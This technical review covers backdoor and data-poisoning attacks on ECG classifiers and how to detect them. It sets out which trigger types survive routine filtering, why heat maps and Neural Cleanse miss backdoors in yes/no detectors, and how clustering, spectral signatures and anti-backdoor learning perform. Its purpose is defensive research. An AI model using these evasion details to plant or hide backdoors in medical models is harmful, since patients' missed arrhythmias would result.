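A network can learn a pattern that readers can't see because it can add up weak evidence from the whole recording. Suppose that the pattern always has the same shape and position, and that the noise is random. The best possible detector multiplies the recording by the pattern, point by point, and adds up the results. The pattern shifts this sum by d standard deviations:

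d = (a / σ) × √n

Here a is the RMS of the pattern, σ is the RMS of the noise, and n is the number of independent values. One lead filtered at 40 Hz has about 800 independent values in ten seconds. If the pattern is as strong as the noise, d is about 28, and this detector easily detects the pattern. Real noise is less random and real networks are less efficient, but a d of 28 leaves a wide margin for both. Software that compares many recordings can use the same principle to look for poisoned ones.

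### Who looks at the training data

One person spending ten seconds on each recording would need 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years, to look through the 10.8 million ECGs used to train ECGFounder. Developers of large models therefore rely on software. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) used 873,710 ECGs from a Dutch hospital. The labels came from the ECG machine's program, with a physician's corrections where these existed.

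People check smaller collections more closely. Cardiologists went through all of Moody and Mark's MIT-BIH recordings. *CARDIAC-FM*, which describes a model for predicting cardiovascular risk, used two groups of recordings that a specialist centre had reviewed for technical errors and quality. But the reviewers were looking for abnormal beats or faulty recordings, not for a faint pattern in an otherwise good recording.

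Automatic quality checks can also miss triggers. *Signal Quality Assessment of a Novel ECG Electrode for Motion Artifact Reduction* (Halvaei, Sörnmo and Stridh, 2021) describes two scores based on how closely successive heartbeats resemble each other. Scores like these respond to irregular noise, such as that from running, but not to a small change that every beat shares.

Even a person who sees the pattern may disregard it. Jia and Liao (2025) argue in *SCAR*, a paper on adversarial examples for ECGs, that clinicians easily recognise fast jitter as a technical artefact and dismiss it. They present this as a weakness of attacks that add jitter, because the clinician then reads the heartbeat underneath. They give no data from clinicians to support this, though it fits how people are trained to read ECGs.

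An annotator who ignores the ripple in a training recording leaves it there for the model to learn. Once the model is in use, ignoring the same ripple in a patient's ECG works against the backdoor, because the cardiologist can still spot the arrhythmia and overrule the model.

### Variation between patients and devices

ECG amplitudes range from 10 µV to 5 mV, according to *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis*. Because they vary so much, a reader has no single normal trace to compare with a suspicious one.

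Jia and Liao report that heartbeats differ too much between patients for a single adversarial pattern of at most 10 µV to work on all of them. The fitted triggers average almost exactly 10 µV, but this result doesn't apply to backdoors, because poisoned training teaches the model to respond to the trigger.

Software can easily detect differences between devices that people may not see. In one test described below, a simple classifier told two ECG devices apart almost perfectly from an encoder's representations, even among patients with the same diagnosis.

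### The case that signals are harder to poison

Jiang and colleagues argue that short signals leave an attacker little room, which also makes a trigger harder to hide. Besides being weak, their fixed patches were conspicuous because they changed 5% of a beat's 140 values, making seven values jump between the signal's extremes.

The argument is weaker for longer recordings. A ten-second, twelve-lead ECG has 60,000 values, more than the 50,176 pixels in a common 224 by 224 image. Many of the ECG values are redundant because neighbouring points are similar and some leads can be calculated from others, but neighbouring pixels in an image are similar too.

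Noise may also hinder the attacker. Jia and Liao found that adversarial patterns computed from one noisy dataset transferred poorly to other data. They suspect that models trained on noisy signals learn to ignore small local changes. Such models may also learn triggers less readily, but this is an open question.

### What routine filters remove

Filtering can remove a trigger before the model sees it. For the usual linear filters, the effect is easy to state. If F is the filter, x the recording and t an added trigger, then:

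F(x + t) = F(x) + F(t)

The filter reduces the trigger t to F(t), the part at frequencies the filter lets through. If F(t) is zero, the filter has removed the trigger. If a trigger instead mixes the leads using a weight matrix W, applying the same filter to every lead leaves the mixing intact, because F(Wx) = W F(x).

| Processing step | Removes or weakens | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter at 0.5 Hz | Added slow drift | Hum, pulses, faster fitted patterns, lead mixing |
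| Notch filter at 50 or 60 Hz | Hum at that frequency | Hum at other frequencies, most of a pulse, lead mixing |
| Low-pass filter at 40 Hz | Mains hum, sharp edges of patches and pulses | Slower patterns, the broad part of a pulse, lead mixing |
| Low-pass filter at 150 Hz | Very fast ripples | Mains hum and most other triggers |
| Resampling at a lower rate | Frequencies above half the new rate | Slower patterns, lead mixing |
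| Combining beats into a median beat | Hum and pulses out of step with the heart | Patterns that repeat in every beat, lead mixing |

The filter settings best suited to diagnosis remove the least from the signal. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education site, gives a recommended upper limit of at least 150 Hz for a standard twelve-lead ECG, or 250 Hz for children, so that the filter does not distort the height and width of the waves. GE HealthCare's *ECG Signal Quality* also recommends 150 Hz, although machines offer 40 and 100 Hz settings too.

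Developers of models and small monitors often filter more heavily. The single-lead recorder in *Reusable and Soft Self-Adhesive Epidermal Electrodes for Human Skin* kept 0.5 to 40 Hz, so it didn't need a separate notch filter for mains hum. *Sleep Apnea Detection Based on Multi-Scale Residual Network* kept 3 to 45 Hz. Filtering to either range would weaken a mains-hum trigger considerably.

Linear filters can't remove every trigger and still preserve the heartbeat signal. Halvaei and colleagues point out that motion and muscle noise overlap so much with the QRS complex in frequency that linear filters can't separate them. The same applies to a trigger in that frequency range.

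If a filter removes the trigger from the training data, the model never learns the backdoor. If the filter is applied only to patients' recordings, the backdoor stays in the model, and a later change to the filter settings could let the trigger through and activate it.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The MIT-BIH recordings contain an accidental device signature. The recorders ran on batteries, so most of the mains hum entered during playback. According to PhysioNet, staff digitised some tapes at twice normal speed, which moved the hum in those recordings from 60 Hz to 30 Hz. Neither a 60 Hz notch filter nor a 40 Hz low-pass filter removes the 30 Hz hum. If these tapes had a different mix of arrhythmias from the rest, a network could use the hum as a shortcut.

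*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such signatures. It used 8,888 ECGs from PTB-XL, recorded on two devices at the same site. On one device, 82% of the recordings were normal, compared with 29% on the other. The odds of a normal ECG were therefore about eleven times as high on the first device, so a model could gain accuracy just by recognising the device.

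The team left each pretrained encoder unchanged and trained two simple classifiers on its representations. They trained the exposed classifier on the original data and the control classifier on the same recordings, weighted so that device and diagnosis were unrelated. They then tested both on recordings from other patients, weighted so that the link between device and diagnosis was either the same as in the original training data or reversed.

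They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. If D is the AUROC with the original link minus the AUROC with the reversed link, the measure of reliance on the device is:

G = D(exposed) − D(control)

Subtracting the control's result removes any loss unrelated to the link. If G indicated reliance, the team removed one direction from the representations, the one that best separated the devices. They accepted this remedy only if it reduced G more than any of 100 random removals did and probably lowered AUROC by no more than 0.01.

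| | ECGFounder | ECGFounder, another pair of devices | CLEF-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| G before removal | 0.023 | 0.00007 | 0.060 |
| G after removal | 0.002 | – | 0.022 |
| Change in ordinary AUROC | −0.004 | – | −0.039 |
| Result | Reliance, remedy accepted | No reliance | Reliance, remedy rejected |

In the second pair, device and diagnosis were almost unrelated, so there was no shortcut to learn. The direction removed from CLEF-Small, a single-lead encoder, also carried medical information. CLEF-Small relied on the device more than ECGFounder did, even though the device was harder to identify from its representations (within each diagnosis, the AUROC was 0.90 for CLEF-Small and 0.96 for ECGFounder). The presence of a device signature in a representation therefore does not show that a classifier uses it.

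The difference between devices here reflects more than hardware, because the two machines were also used at different times and on different patients. A classifier given only age, sex and recording year reached a G of 0.061, as high as CLEF-Small's. Much of the apparent device effect may therefore come from differences between patients.

The team's EEG test isolates the technical signature better. An EEG measures each electrode against a reference, and software can recalculate the recording using a different reference. Mussabayeva and colleagues trained a classifier on data in which one reference usually came with an abnormal diagnosis. Its AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.22 when they reversed that link. Changing only the reference flipped its answer for 44.5% of the recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control. Recalculating a reference is a form of channel mixing, so a routine processing step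 acted much like a trigger.

A link between a signature and a diagnosis doesn't prove tampering. Wrong labels are better evidence, though not conclusive. If recordings with the signature show arrhythmias but are labeled "normal", someone may have changed the labels, or the device's software may have misread the recordings. If the labels are correct, the cause could be a difference between hospitals or clean-label poisoning. PhysioTRACE also relies on metadata that identifies the device behind each recording, so it can't search for a trigger that the metadata doesn't record.

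### Backdoors that ordinary noise sets off

A planted trigger can also occur naturally. The invented corpus contains 500 poisoned tachycardias with a ripple and 10,000 correctly labelled tachycardias. Suppose that 2% of the correctly labelled ones, or 200, also contain the ripple. Then 500 of the 700 tachycardias with the ripple are labelled "normal", so the model still learns to miss them. It would also miss the 2% of new tachycardias that contain the ripple by chance, and overall sensitivity would fall from 95% to about 93%. A hospital might notice the drop but blame it on poor recordings.

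The threshold is 5%. Above it, more than 500 correctly labelled tachycardias contain the ripple, so they outnumber the poisoned ones and the backdoor fails. An attacker who imitates very common noise may therefore end up without a working backdoor, but if the noise is less common, unexplained misses may expose it.

### Heat maps of what a model attends to

A heat map colours the parts of a recording that supposedly influenced a model's answer. If a model classified a tachycardia as normal because of a pulse in one corner, the map should in principle highlight that pulse.

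Arends and colleagues compared 12 ways of making such maps. They reduced each of their 873,710 ECGs to a median beat and trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses. They made the maps from a test set of 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients. All the networks classified well, with average AUROCs above 0.95, but different families of methods gave maps with little resemblance to each other. Maps made with the same method also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For most methods, the average correlation between these maps was 0.41 to 0.65, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

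The team also replaced the 30% of each signal that a map ranked as most important. With SmoothGrad maps, AUROC fell to about 0.50, which showed that the network relied on the replaced parts. With maps from GradCAM, a popular method, AUROC was still 0.92. But when the researchers scrambled a network's weights, SmoothGrad's maps still somewhat resembled the originals, as did maps from two other methods, including saliency, the simplest. The maps from these three methods therefore partly reflect the signal itself rather than what the network has learned.

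None of these networks was meant to contain a backdoor, and median beats leave out much of the noise where a trigger might be hidden. The evidence on planted triggers comes mainly from images. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) poisoned 10% of their medical images and tried three heat-map methods on the resulting networks.

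| Trigger | Attack success rate | Did the heat maps reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pen marks on skin photographs | 96% | Yes, with all three methods |
| Barely changed black background in brain scans | 100% | Only with saliency |
| Slight distortion across the whole brain scan | 96% | Not clearly |

The distortion is the closest parallel to a ripple across an ECG. It overlapped the brain's real features, so the maps could not separate the two. Saliency did best overall, but it is one of the methods whose maps still partly resembled the originals after Arends and colleagues scrambled the model's weights. A single map that highlights an odd region is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to establish that something is wrong with the model.

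Jiang and colleagues made GradCAM maps for time series converted from animal outlines. When the trigger was mains hum, the map showed no obvious suspicious region. Their fitted pattern was the only trigger in the example that fooled the model, and it changed the map in several places instead of one.

A heat map of a single recording also can't reveal a trigger that the recording doesn't contain. *Explainability Matters* (2021) found that maps of medical images changed when a trigger was present, but it compared clean and altered versions of the same image. *Rethinking interpretation* (2023) points out that maps of individual images can't identify a backdoor if nobody knows which images contain the trigger. It instead computes a general map for each label. This method revealed visible triggers in photographs, but the paper did not test it on invisible ones.

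*NeuronInspect* (2019) doesn't need a triggered image because it compares maps of clean images across labels. It assumes that the map for the target label highlights the same small, compact area in every image. A pulse at a fixed point in a recording could fit that description, but a ten-second ripple would not.

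## Finding poisoned recordings in the training data

Tests of a finished model tend to miss backdoors, but a developer who has the training data can search it for poisoned recordings. A cardiologist who rereads a poisoned recording of tachycardia can see that its "normal" label is wrong, even without noticing the trigger.

### How many recordings to re-read

Suppose that a share p of a pool of recordings is poisoned, and that the reader recognises every wrong label. The probability that n randomly chosen recordings include no poisoned one is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives:

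n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

In the invented corpus, 500 of the 90,000 recordings labelled "normal" are poisoned tachycardias, so a reader needs to check a sample of 538. If the sample comes only from the tampering hospital's 5,000 "normal" recordings, 29 are enough. The table also includes a corpus as large as ECGFounder's with 250 poisoned recordings, because 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor the language models that Souly and colleagues tested.

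| Pool | Poisoned recordings | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 90,000 "normal" recordings in the invented corpus | 500 | 538 |
| The tampering hospital's 5,000 "normal" recordings | 500 | 29 |
| A corpus of 10.8 million recordings | 250 | about 129,000 |
| One hospital's 5,000 recordings within that corpus | 250 | 59 |

Readers' mistakes matter less than the choice of pool. If readers recognise only 90% of the wrong labels, the first two figures rise to 598 and 32.

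### What records of origin are worth

The figure of 29 applies only if someone already suspects the right hospital. Otherwise, the reader has to sample every hospital. If the 90,000 recordings came from 18 hospitals of equal size, sampling 29 from each would take 522 readings, hardly fewer than 538.

Records of which hospital each recording came from become much more useful once a reader has found wrong labels. At ten seconds per recording, checking the 5,000 recordings from the affected hospital takes about 14 hours, while checking all 90,000 takes 250 hours. The records also help to distinguish tampering from honest mistakes. If 0.5% of "normal" labels are wrong by accident, the chance of finding three or more wrong labels among 29 recordings from a given hospital is about 1 in 2,400, and the chance of finding this at any of the 18 hospitals is still below 1%. Such a cluster could also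 come from ECG software that misreads one kind of arrhythmia, but either way the hospital's data need attention.

A developer loses these advantages when the source of each recording is missing from a pooled collection. In federated learning, the central party knows the source but can't read the recordings, so the hospitals would have to check their own data or let an outsider check it.

Some older defences against poisoning, including one that groups data by origin, judge data by how it affects a model's accuracy. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explain in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this approach does not work for backdoors, because the developer has no test data with the trigger and so the harm never shows up in the measured accuracy.

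Re-reading recordings to check their labels cannot detect clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. Records of where each recording came from still narrow the search, because a trigger added at one hospital will be common in that hospital's recordings and rare elsewhere. However, a harmless hum from the hospital's machines will show the same pattern.

### Activation clustering

Software can shortlist recordings for the reader. The method that Chen's team proposed (a different team from the one behind *ECGadv*) starts from the observation that a network can reach the same answer for different reasons. It calls an ordinary recording normal because it finds normal heartbeats. It calls a poisoned tachycardia normal because it finds signs of tachycardia together with the trigger. The two should therefore have different representations. The steps are:

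1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training recording through it and save the representation from the last hidden layer.
3. Take all recordings with the same label and compress each representation to about ten numbers.
4. Split them into two groups with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each recording to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether one of the groups is poison, then do the same for the other labels.

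The last step is the difficult one. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two groups whether or not the data is poisoned.

Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide whether a class was poisoned. The simplest compares the sizes of the two groups. The smaller group held 30% to 47% of the data in clean classes, while in poisoned classes its share usually about matched the share of poisoned data. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the groups separate. The score was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually higher for poisoned ones, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

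The most reliable way to check a group of recordings for poisoning was to train a new model without that group and then use the model to classify it. The group is suspect if the new model assigns most of its recordings the same label and that label differs from the one in the training data. In the invented corpus, a model trained without the poisoned recordings would label most of them as tachycardia.

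With 10% of each class poisoned, the method sorted handwritten digits into poisoned and clean with nearly 100% accuracy. Clustering the raw images instead of the representations was 58.6% accurate. The method also worked almost perfectly when the team merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. They suggest that a network does not need to learn differences within a class, so natural variety splits the class less sharply than poison does.

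This is encouraging for a "normal" class with many different patients, provided that the network learned only its task. Pretrained encoders retain much more information than the task requires. In the PhysioTRACE experiments, ECGFounder's representations revealed which device had made a recording, even among patients with the same diagnosis. K-means might therefore group such representations by device instead of separating poisoned recordings from clean ones.

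The small share of poisoned recordings is a bigger problem. Chen's team poisoned 10% to 33% of a class, whereas the 500 poisoned recordings in the invented corpus make up 0.56% of the "normal" class. A group that small has little influence on where k-means places its centres.

Other researchers found the method less reliable, even on images. According to the 2021 overview, poisoned and clean representations don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of only clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included images with a trigger.

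### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace the two groups with a score for each sample. They also train a network on the untrusted data and work through one label at a time. Let r(i) be the representation of recording i, and r̄ the average over the n recordings with that label. Subtracting r̄ from each representation centres the data. The differences form the rows of a matrix, and the top singular vector v of this matrix is the direction of length one along which the recordings spread out most. The score is the squared projection onto that direction:

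s(i) = ((r(i) − r̄) · v)²

The defender deletes the recordings with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

This works if the poison is what spreads the class out most. Suppose that the poisoned recordings make up a share ε of the class and that their average lies a distance D from the average of the clean ones. They then add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction. If this is much larger than the natural variance, v points towards the poison, and the poisoned recordings receive the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups almost completely if:

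D² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here σ² is an upper limit on the natural variance in any direction. For the whole "normal" class of the invented corpus, ε is 0.56% and D must be at least about 33σ. If the defender scores the tampering hospital's "normal" recordings separately, ε rises to 10% and about 7.7σ is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its constant is not exact. Splitting the data by origin helps whatever the constant is, so records of origin are useful to the software as well as to the human reader.

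In tests on small photographs, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, the method often removed every poisoned image. In the worst result from the main tests, 57 of 250 remained. The backdoor was also weakest in that case, with an attack success rate of 74.2% before removal. After retraining with the 57 images still in the data, the rate fell to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

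*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines the method for models that read program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) builds on it for federated learning. *SCRUB-FL* does not square the scores, and it flags those far above the average. This can miss the poison, because v and −v describe the same direction and the software may return either, so the poison may get very low scores instead of very high ones.

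In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) used activation clustering and spectral signatures to pick out the most suspicious 1% of a set of images. Both methods did well against two of six attacks and poorly against the other four, including one that laid a sine wave over the whole image. Li's team suggests that complex triggers covering the whole image leave no clear mark in the representations. This is the most worrying evidence for ECGs because mains hum and fitted patterns used as triggers also cover the whole recording.

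### Rare arrhythmias and unusual patients

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both flag recordings that differ from most others with the same label. They can therefore flag legitimate recordings of rare arrhythmias or of healthy patients with unusual hearts. For example, some people have wide QRS complexes because one branch of the heart's conducting system is blocked. When their hearts beat fast, the ECG can look like ventricular tachycardia even though the rhythm starts normally. A model trained without such recordings may well classify them as ventricular tachycardia, so even the reclassification test could wrongly flag them as poisoned.

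Deleting the flagged recordings can also remove many clean ones. Tran's team removes 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned samples from every label, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker targeted. If the defender of the invented corpus allows for 500 poisoned recordings, the method deletes 750 recordings labelled "normal" and 750 labelled "tachycardia". At least 250 of the "normal" recordings are clean. All 750 of the "tachycardia" recordings are real tachycardias. They make up 7.5% of the correctly labelled tachycardias and are the ones that vary most from the average. If an unusual form of tachycardia occurs in only 300 recordings, the method could delete all of them, and the new model would then miss that form even without an attack. In a dataset with many diagnoses, any label with 750 recordings or fewer would disappear.

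*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is equivalent to finding and deleting the corrupted samples, so developers may have to identify the poison somehow. Before deleting anything, a developer can have a cardiologist look at the flagged recordings. Reading 750 of them takes about two hours. Even if only 75 were poisoned, 29 readings would probably reveal one, the same number as when the reader already knows which hospital to suspect. The shortlist doesn't help a reader find clean-label poisoning, because the flagged recordings would still have correct labels.

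### Isolating what the model learns too fast

Anti-backdoor learning, a two-stage method proposed by Li's team, uses the early drop in the loss on poisoned samples. The team saw this drop in all nine image attacks it examined.

In the first stage, whenever a sample's loss drops below a fixed threshold, the training program adjusts the weights to raise it again. Clean samples stay near the threshold, but the loss on poisoned samples still tends to fall below it because the network learns them so fast. After 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the program isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.

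In the second stage, the network continues to learn from the other samples and unlearns the isolated ones:

loss = average loss on the other samples − average loss on the isolated samples

The minus sign makes the network worse at giving the isolated samples their assigned label. The program doesn't need to find all the poisoned samples, because those it isolates share a trigger and a target label with those it misses. Across ten attacks on one image dataset, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. Two of the ten were clean-label attacks, and their success rates fell below 0.1%. One of these two used the sine wave that activation clustering and spectral signatures had detected poorly.

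The method depends on the network learning the poison first, which does not always happen. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that the loss usually falls faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, especially at higher poisoning rates, but that in some BadNets attacks it was no lower on the poisoned samples. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that the assumption becomes unreliable when the trigger is small or the poisoning rate is low.

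In an ECG corpus made up mostly of normal recordings, the samples with the lowest loss may just be textbook normal ECGs. In the invented corpus, the isolated 1% would be 1,000 recordings, at least half of them clean. Li's team also suspects that triggers that blend into the background are harder to isolate because clean images can contain similar patterns. A trigger that resembles ordinary ECG noise could be harder to isolate for the same reason.

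Guo and colleagues propose an alternative that needs ten verified samples per class. It averages their representations within each class and treats a training sample as clean only if the nearest average is that of its labeled class. It also makes the network unlearn samples that lie far from all the verified ones. The method kept attack success below 10% in three benchmark attacks, while with every competing method, at least one of the attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. A cardiologist could verify ten ECGs per class in minutes. But ten normal ECGs can't represent every healthy patient and device, so unusual patients might again look suspicious.

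Guo's team also warns against relying on methods that first train without labels. These methods can break the link between a trigger and a false label, but clean-label poisoning uses no false labels, so the network can learn the trigger as a feature of the target class. This warning is relevant to ECG encoders that learn without diagnoses.

### E2ABL and the test on heartbeats

Jiang and colleagues extended anti-backdoor learning into E2ABL, which they describe as the first backdoor defence for time-series models, and tested both methods on heartbeats. E2ABL attaches a small extra classifier, called a second output head, to the network's early layers. These layers can learn a simple trigger but not the whole medical task, which lets the second head pick out poisoned recordings.

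The second head first trains alone on all the data for two epochs. The program then scores each sample by how steeply its loss has fallen. If L(i) is the sample's loss after epoch i, the score is:

Δ = sum over i ≥ 2 of (L(i) − L(i − 1)) / (i − 1)²

When dividing the samples, the program gives early changes the most weight. It marks the 20% of samples with the steepest falls as suspect and uses them to train only the second head, which gets better at recognising the trigger. The other 80% are used to train the main head. The program updates both sets after every epoch.

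For the 1% of samples with the steepest falls, the program takes the label that the second head gives most of them as the attacker's target label. It then replaces that label with the other label to which the main head assigns the highest probability, and trains the main head on the corrected samples. After training, the developer removes the second head.

Jiang's team compared E2ABL with three other defences on ECG5000, at a poisoning rate of 10%. These included fine-pruning, which combines pruning with retraining, and attention distillation, which retrains the network to focus on the same features as a copy adapted to clean data. The team tested the defences against two versions of TimeTrojan and the fitted patterns from its earlier work.

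| Defence | Attack success, average of three attacks | Attack success, fitted patterns | Clean accuracy, average of three attacks | Accuracy after training on untampered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 98.7% | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 36.0% | 58.7% | 63.5% | 95.5% |
| Attention distillation | 23.8% | 45.2% | 72.5% | 96.9% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 4.2% | 10.8% | 92.4% | 97.4% |
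| E2ABL | 3.1% | 8.6% | 95.7% | 99.4% |

Both forms of anti-backdoor learning did far better than the two repair methods, which also made the model much less accurate. E2ABL and the original method differ little in attack success but more clearly in accuracy. On untampered data, the original method raised the error rate from 0.4% to 2.6%, while E2ABL raised it only to 0.6%. This loss of accuracy matters because most developers who use such a defence will have clean data. Some of the remaining 3.1% attack success may be ordinary errors, since the paper doesn't report how often an untampered model gives these beats the target label.

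Fitted patterns were the hardest to remove. With E2ABL, attacks using them still succeeded 8.6% of the time on the heartbeats, 14.6% on hand gestures and 16.9% on spoken digits. In the team's image tests, triggers that varied from sample to sample were also among the hardest to isolate. Even fewer than five poisoned images among the supposedly clean ones noticeably raised the attack success rate.

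E2ABL assumes that less than 20% of the data is poisoned, that the network learns the trigger faster than anything else, and that there is a single target label. The first assumption is reasonable for a large ECG collection, and the third is reasonable if the attacker wants to hide arrhythmias as "normal". The second is uncertain at low poisoning rates, and the heartbeat tests used only a 10% rate. The developer must also control the training, so the method can't clean an encoder that someone else has already trained.

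Label correction could go wrong in an unbalanced corpus. The steepest 1% of the invented corpus would again be 1,000 recordings, and "normal" would probably be the most common answer among them even without an attack. With only two labels, the program would relabel any truly normal recordings in this group as tachycardias, which could cause false alarms but should not hide arrhythmias.

The same crude relabelling makes E2ABL useful against clean-label poisoning, because giving poisoned samples a wrong label breaks the link between the trigger and the target. In tests on images, E2ABL reduced the success rates of two clean-label attacks to below 0.3%. The heartbeat tests did not include a clean-label attack.

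### Defences for forecasting models

In 2026, two papers proposed defences for models that predict the next values of a time series, such as traffic flow. An attacker in this setting wants the model to produce a chosen forecast after the trigger appears. *TimeGuard* adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting and found that most barely helped.

In one test on traffic data, the undefended model's forecasts differed from the attacker's target by 14.2 on average, where a larger difference means a weaker attack. Two defences, spectral signatures and anti-backdoor learning, raised the difference only to 15.2 and 14.5. *TimeGuard* gives two reasons for these small gains. The attacker usually alters only some of the channels, so the many clean ones dilute the evidence when a method judges all channels together. The loss on poisoned samples also soon becomes similar to the loss on clean ones, because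 the model predicts continuous values and neighbouring training windows overlap.

TimeGuard therefore checks each channel separately. It starts with a small pool of training windows it treats as reliable. To be included, a window must have a past that a backward-predicting model can reconstruct well from its future. It must also not look too much like other windows, because poisoned windows tend to resemble each other. TimeGuard then gradually expands the pool. This raised the difference from the attacker's target to 39.3, while the error on clean data grew only from 17.6 to 18.0. The defence failed when the researchers checked all channels together.

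Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, ignore the trigger and search for the forecast that the attacker wants. Their method, SafeTime, rests on a property of models trained to minimise squared error. Let Δ be the difference between the values the attacker planted after a trigger and those that would have followed naturally. Then:

forecast after the trigger − natural forecast = average of Δ for such inputs

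If the deviations in the poisoned examples average to zero, there is no backdoor of this kind. An attacker can vary individual examples but has to keep a shared deviation, which recurs in the training data. SafeTime looks for patterns that recur more often than they do at the same time on other days, then replaces the training targets of suspicious channels with estimates from the other channels.

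SafeTime lowered the average success rate of one published attack from 79.5% to 13.8% across five datasets and six types of network, compared with 31.1% for TimeGuard. SafeTime lowered another attack's rate from 54.0% to 32.0%, while TimeGuard left it at 55.1%. Obioma and colleagues also found that, without a trigger, the undefended models' forecasts were close to the attacker's target 15.1% and 35.5% of the time, so SafeTime brought both attacks down to about the rate expected without a backdoor. SafeTime has trouble when only one channel is poisoned, and it can raise false alarms when there are few channels. It flagged 8 of 21 channels in an untampered weather dataset.

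Only part of this applies to ECG classification. A classifier learns separate labels and usually sees separate recordings, so the problem with the loss should be smaller. The heartbeat results for anti-backdoor learning support this. The problem could return if a developer cuts overlapping windows from day-long recordings. Dilution could be a problem for twelve-lead ECGs if the trigger is in only one lead. A defender could check each lead for something the others don't predict, but nobody appears to have tested this against a backdoor.

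SafeTime's search for recurring targets has no direct equivalent in arrhythmia classification. The forecast an attacker plants can stand out because its shape is unusual, but the target label "normal" also appears on most unpoisoned recordings. The closest counterpart is to search for labels that contradict the trace.

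## Testing a trained model for a hidden trigger

A hospital that buys an ECG model or downloads an encoder usually gets the weights without the training recordings, so it can't search the data for wrong labels. It can still run the model on its own recordings, alter them and see how the predictions change. The best-known tests alter recordings in this way to look for the trigger itself. Trigger inversion searches for the smallest pattern that changes the model's predictions to one label. If that pattern is unusually small, the model may contain a backdoor.

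### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* introduced the test that most later work builds on. The test is based on the idea that a tester must change recordings a great deal to make an untampered model give them all the same wrong label. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger is enough, so the change needed to reach the target label can't be larger than the trigger.

The test describes a candidate trigger by a pattern p, which holds the values to insert, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces the recording at each point i:

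x′(i) = (1 − m(i)) × x(i) + m(i) × p(i)

A mask value of 0 leaves the point alone, 1 replaces it, and anything between blends the two. For each label k in turn, the program takes correctly labelled recordings from the other classes and looks for the one mask and pattern that minimise:

average of ℓ(f(x′), k) + λ × sum of m(i)

The first part shrinks as more recordings receive label k, and the second grows with the size of the mask. The program uses the model's weights to work out how to improve the mask, so a hospital that can access a model only through an online service can't run the test in this form.

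The search gives one mask size per label. To decide whether the smallest is suspicious, the program takes the median size and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the sizes from that median:

anomaly index = (median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor, and the label with the smallest mask is the suspected target.

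Suppose a classifier sorts beats of 140 values into five classes. The mask for "normal" has size 30, and the others have sizes 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90, the distances from it are 60, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the MAD is 10. The index for "normal" is 60 / (1.48 × 10), or about 4. If its mask had size 75 instead, the index would be about 1 and the model would pass.

### Why the index fails for yes/no detectors

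Many atrial fibrillation detectors have only two labels. Call the two mask sizes a and b, with a the smaller. The median is halfway between them, so both sizes are the same distance from it:

median − a = (b − a) / 2

MAD = (b − a) / 2

anomaly index = 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67

With two labels, the mask sizes cancel out of the score, so a backdoored detector whose "normal" mask covers a single point gets the same 0.67 as a clean one, and neither can reach 2. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* and conclude that the test does not apply to two-label models.

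Three labels are hardly better. The index stays at 0.67 unless the size gap between the smallest and middle masks is larger than the gap between the middle and largest. It can also exceed 2 by chance, when the two larger masks are close in size. If the three mask sizes of an untampered model were independent draws from a normal distribution, the index would exceed 2 about 23% of the time, although that threshold is supposed to give 95% confidence.

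There is no reason to expect the two masks of a yes/no detector to be the same size in a clean model, so a hospital can't rely on comparing them directly. To make atrial fibrillation look normal, a pattern has to hide irregular spacing across the whole recording, while a few misplaced spikes might be enough to make a normal recording look irregular. The hospital would need to know how large the "normal" mask usually is for this task. It could find out by training several clean detectors of the same design, but if it has the data to do that, it might not need to buy a model.

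### Models with several yes/no outputs

In a multi-label model, the search has to look for a pattern that switches a dangerous finding off, because switching "normal" on is not enough to hide it. For finding k, the program would use only recordings that show k and minimise:

average of ℓ(f_k(x′), "no") + λ × sum of m(i)

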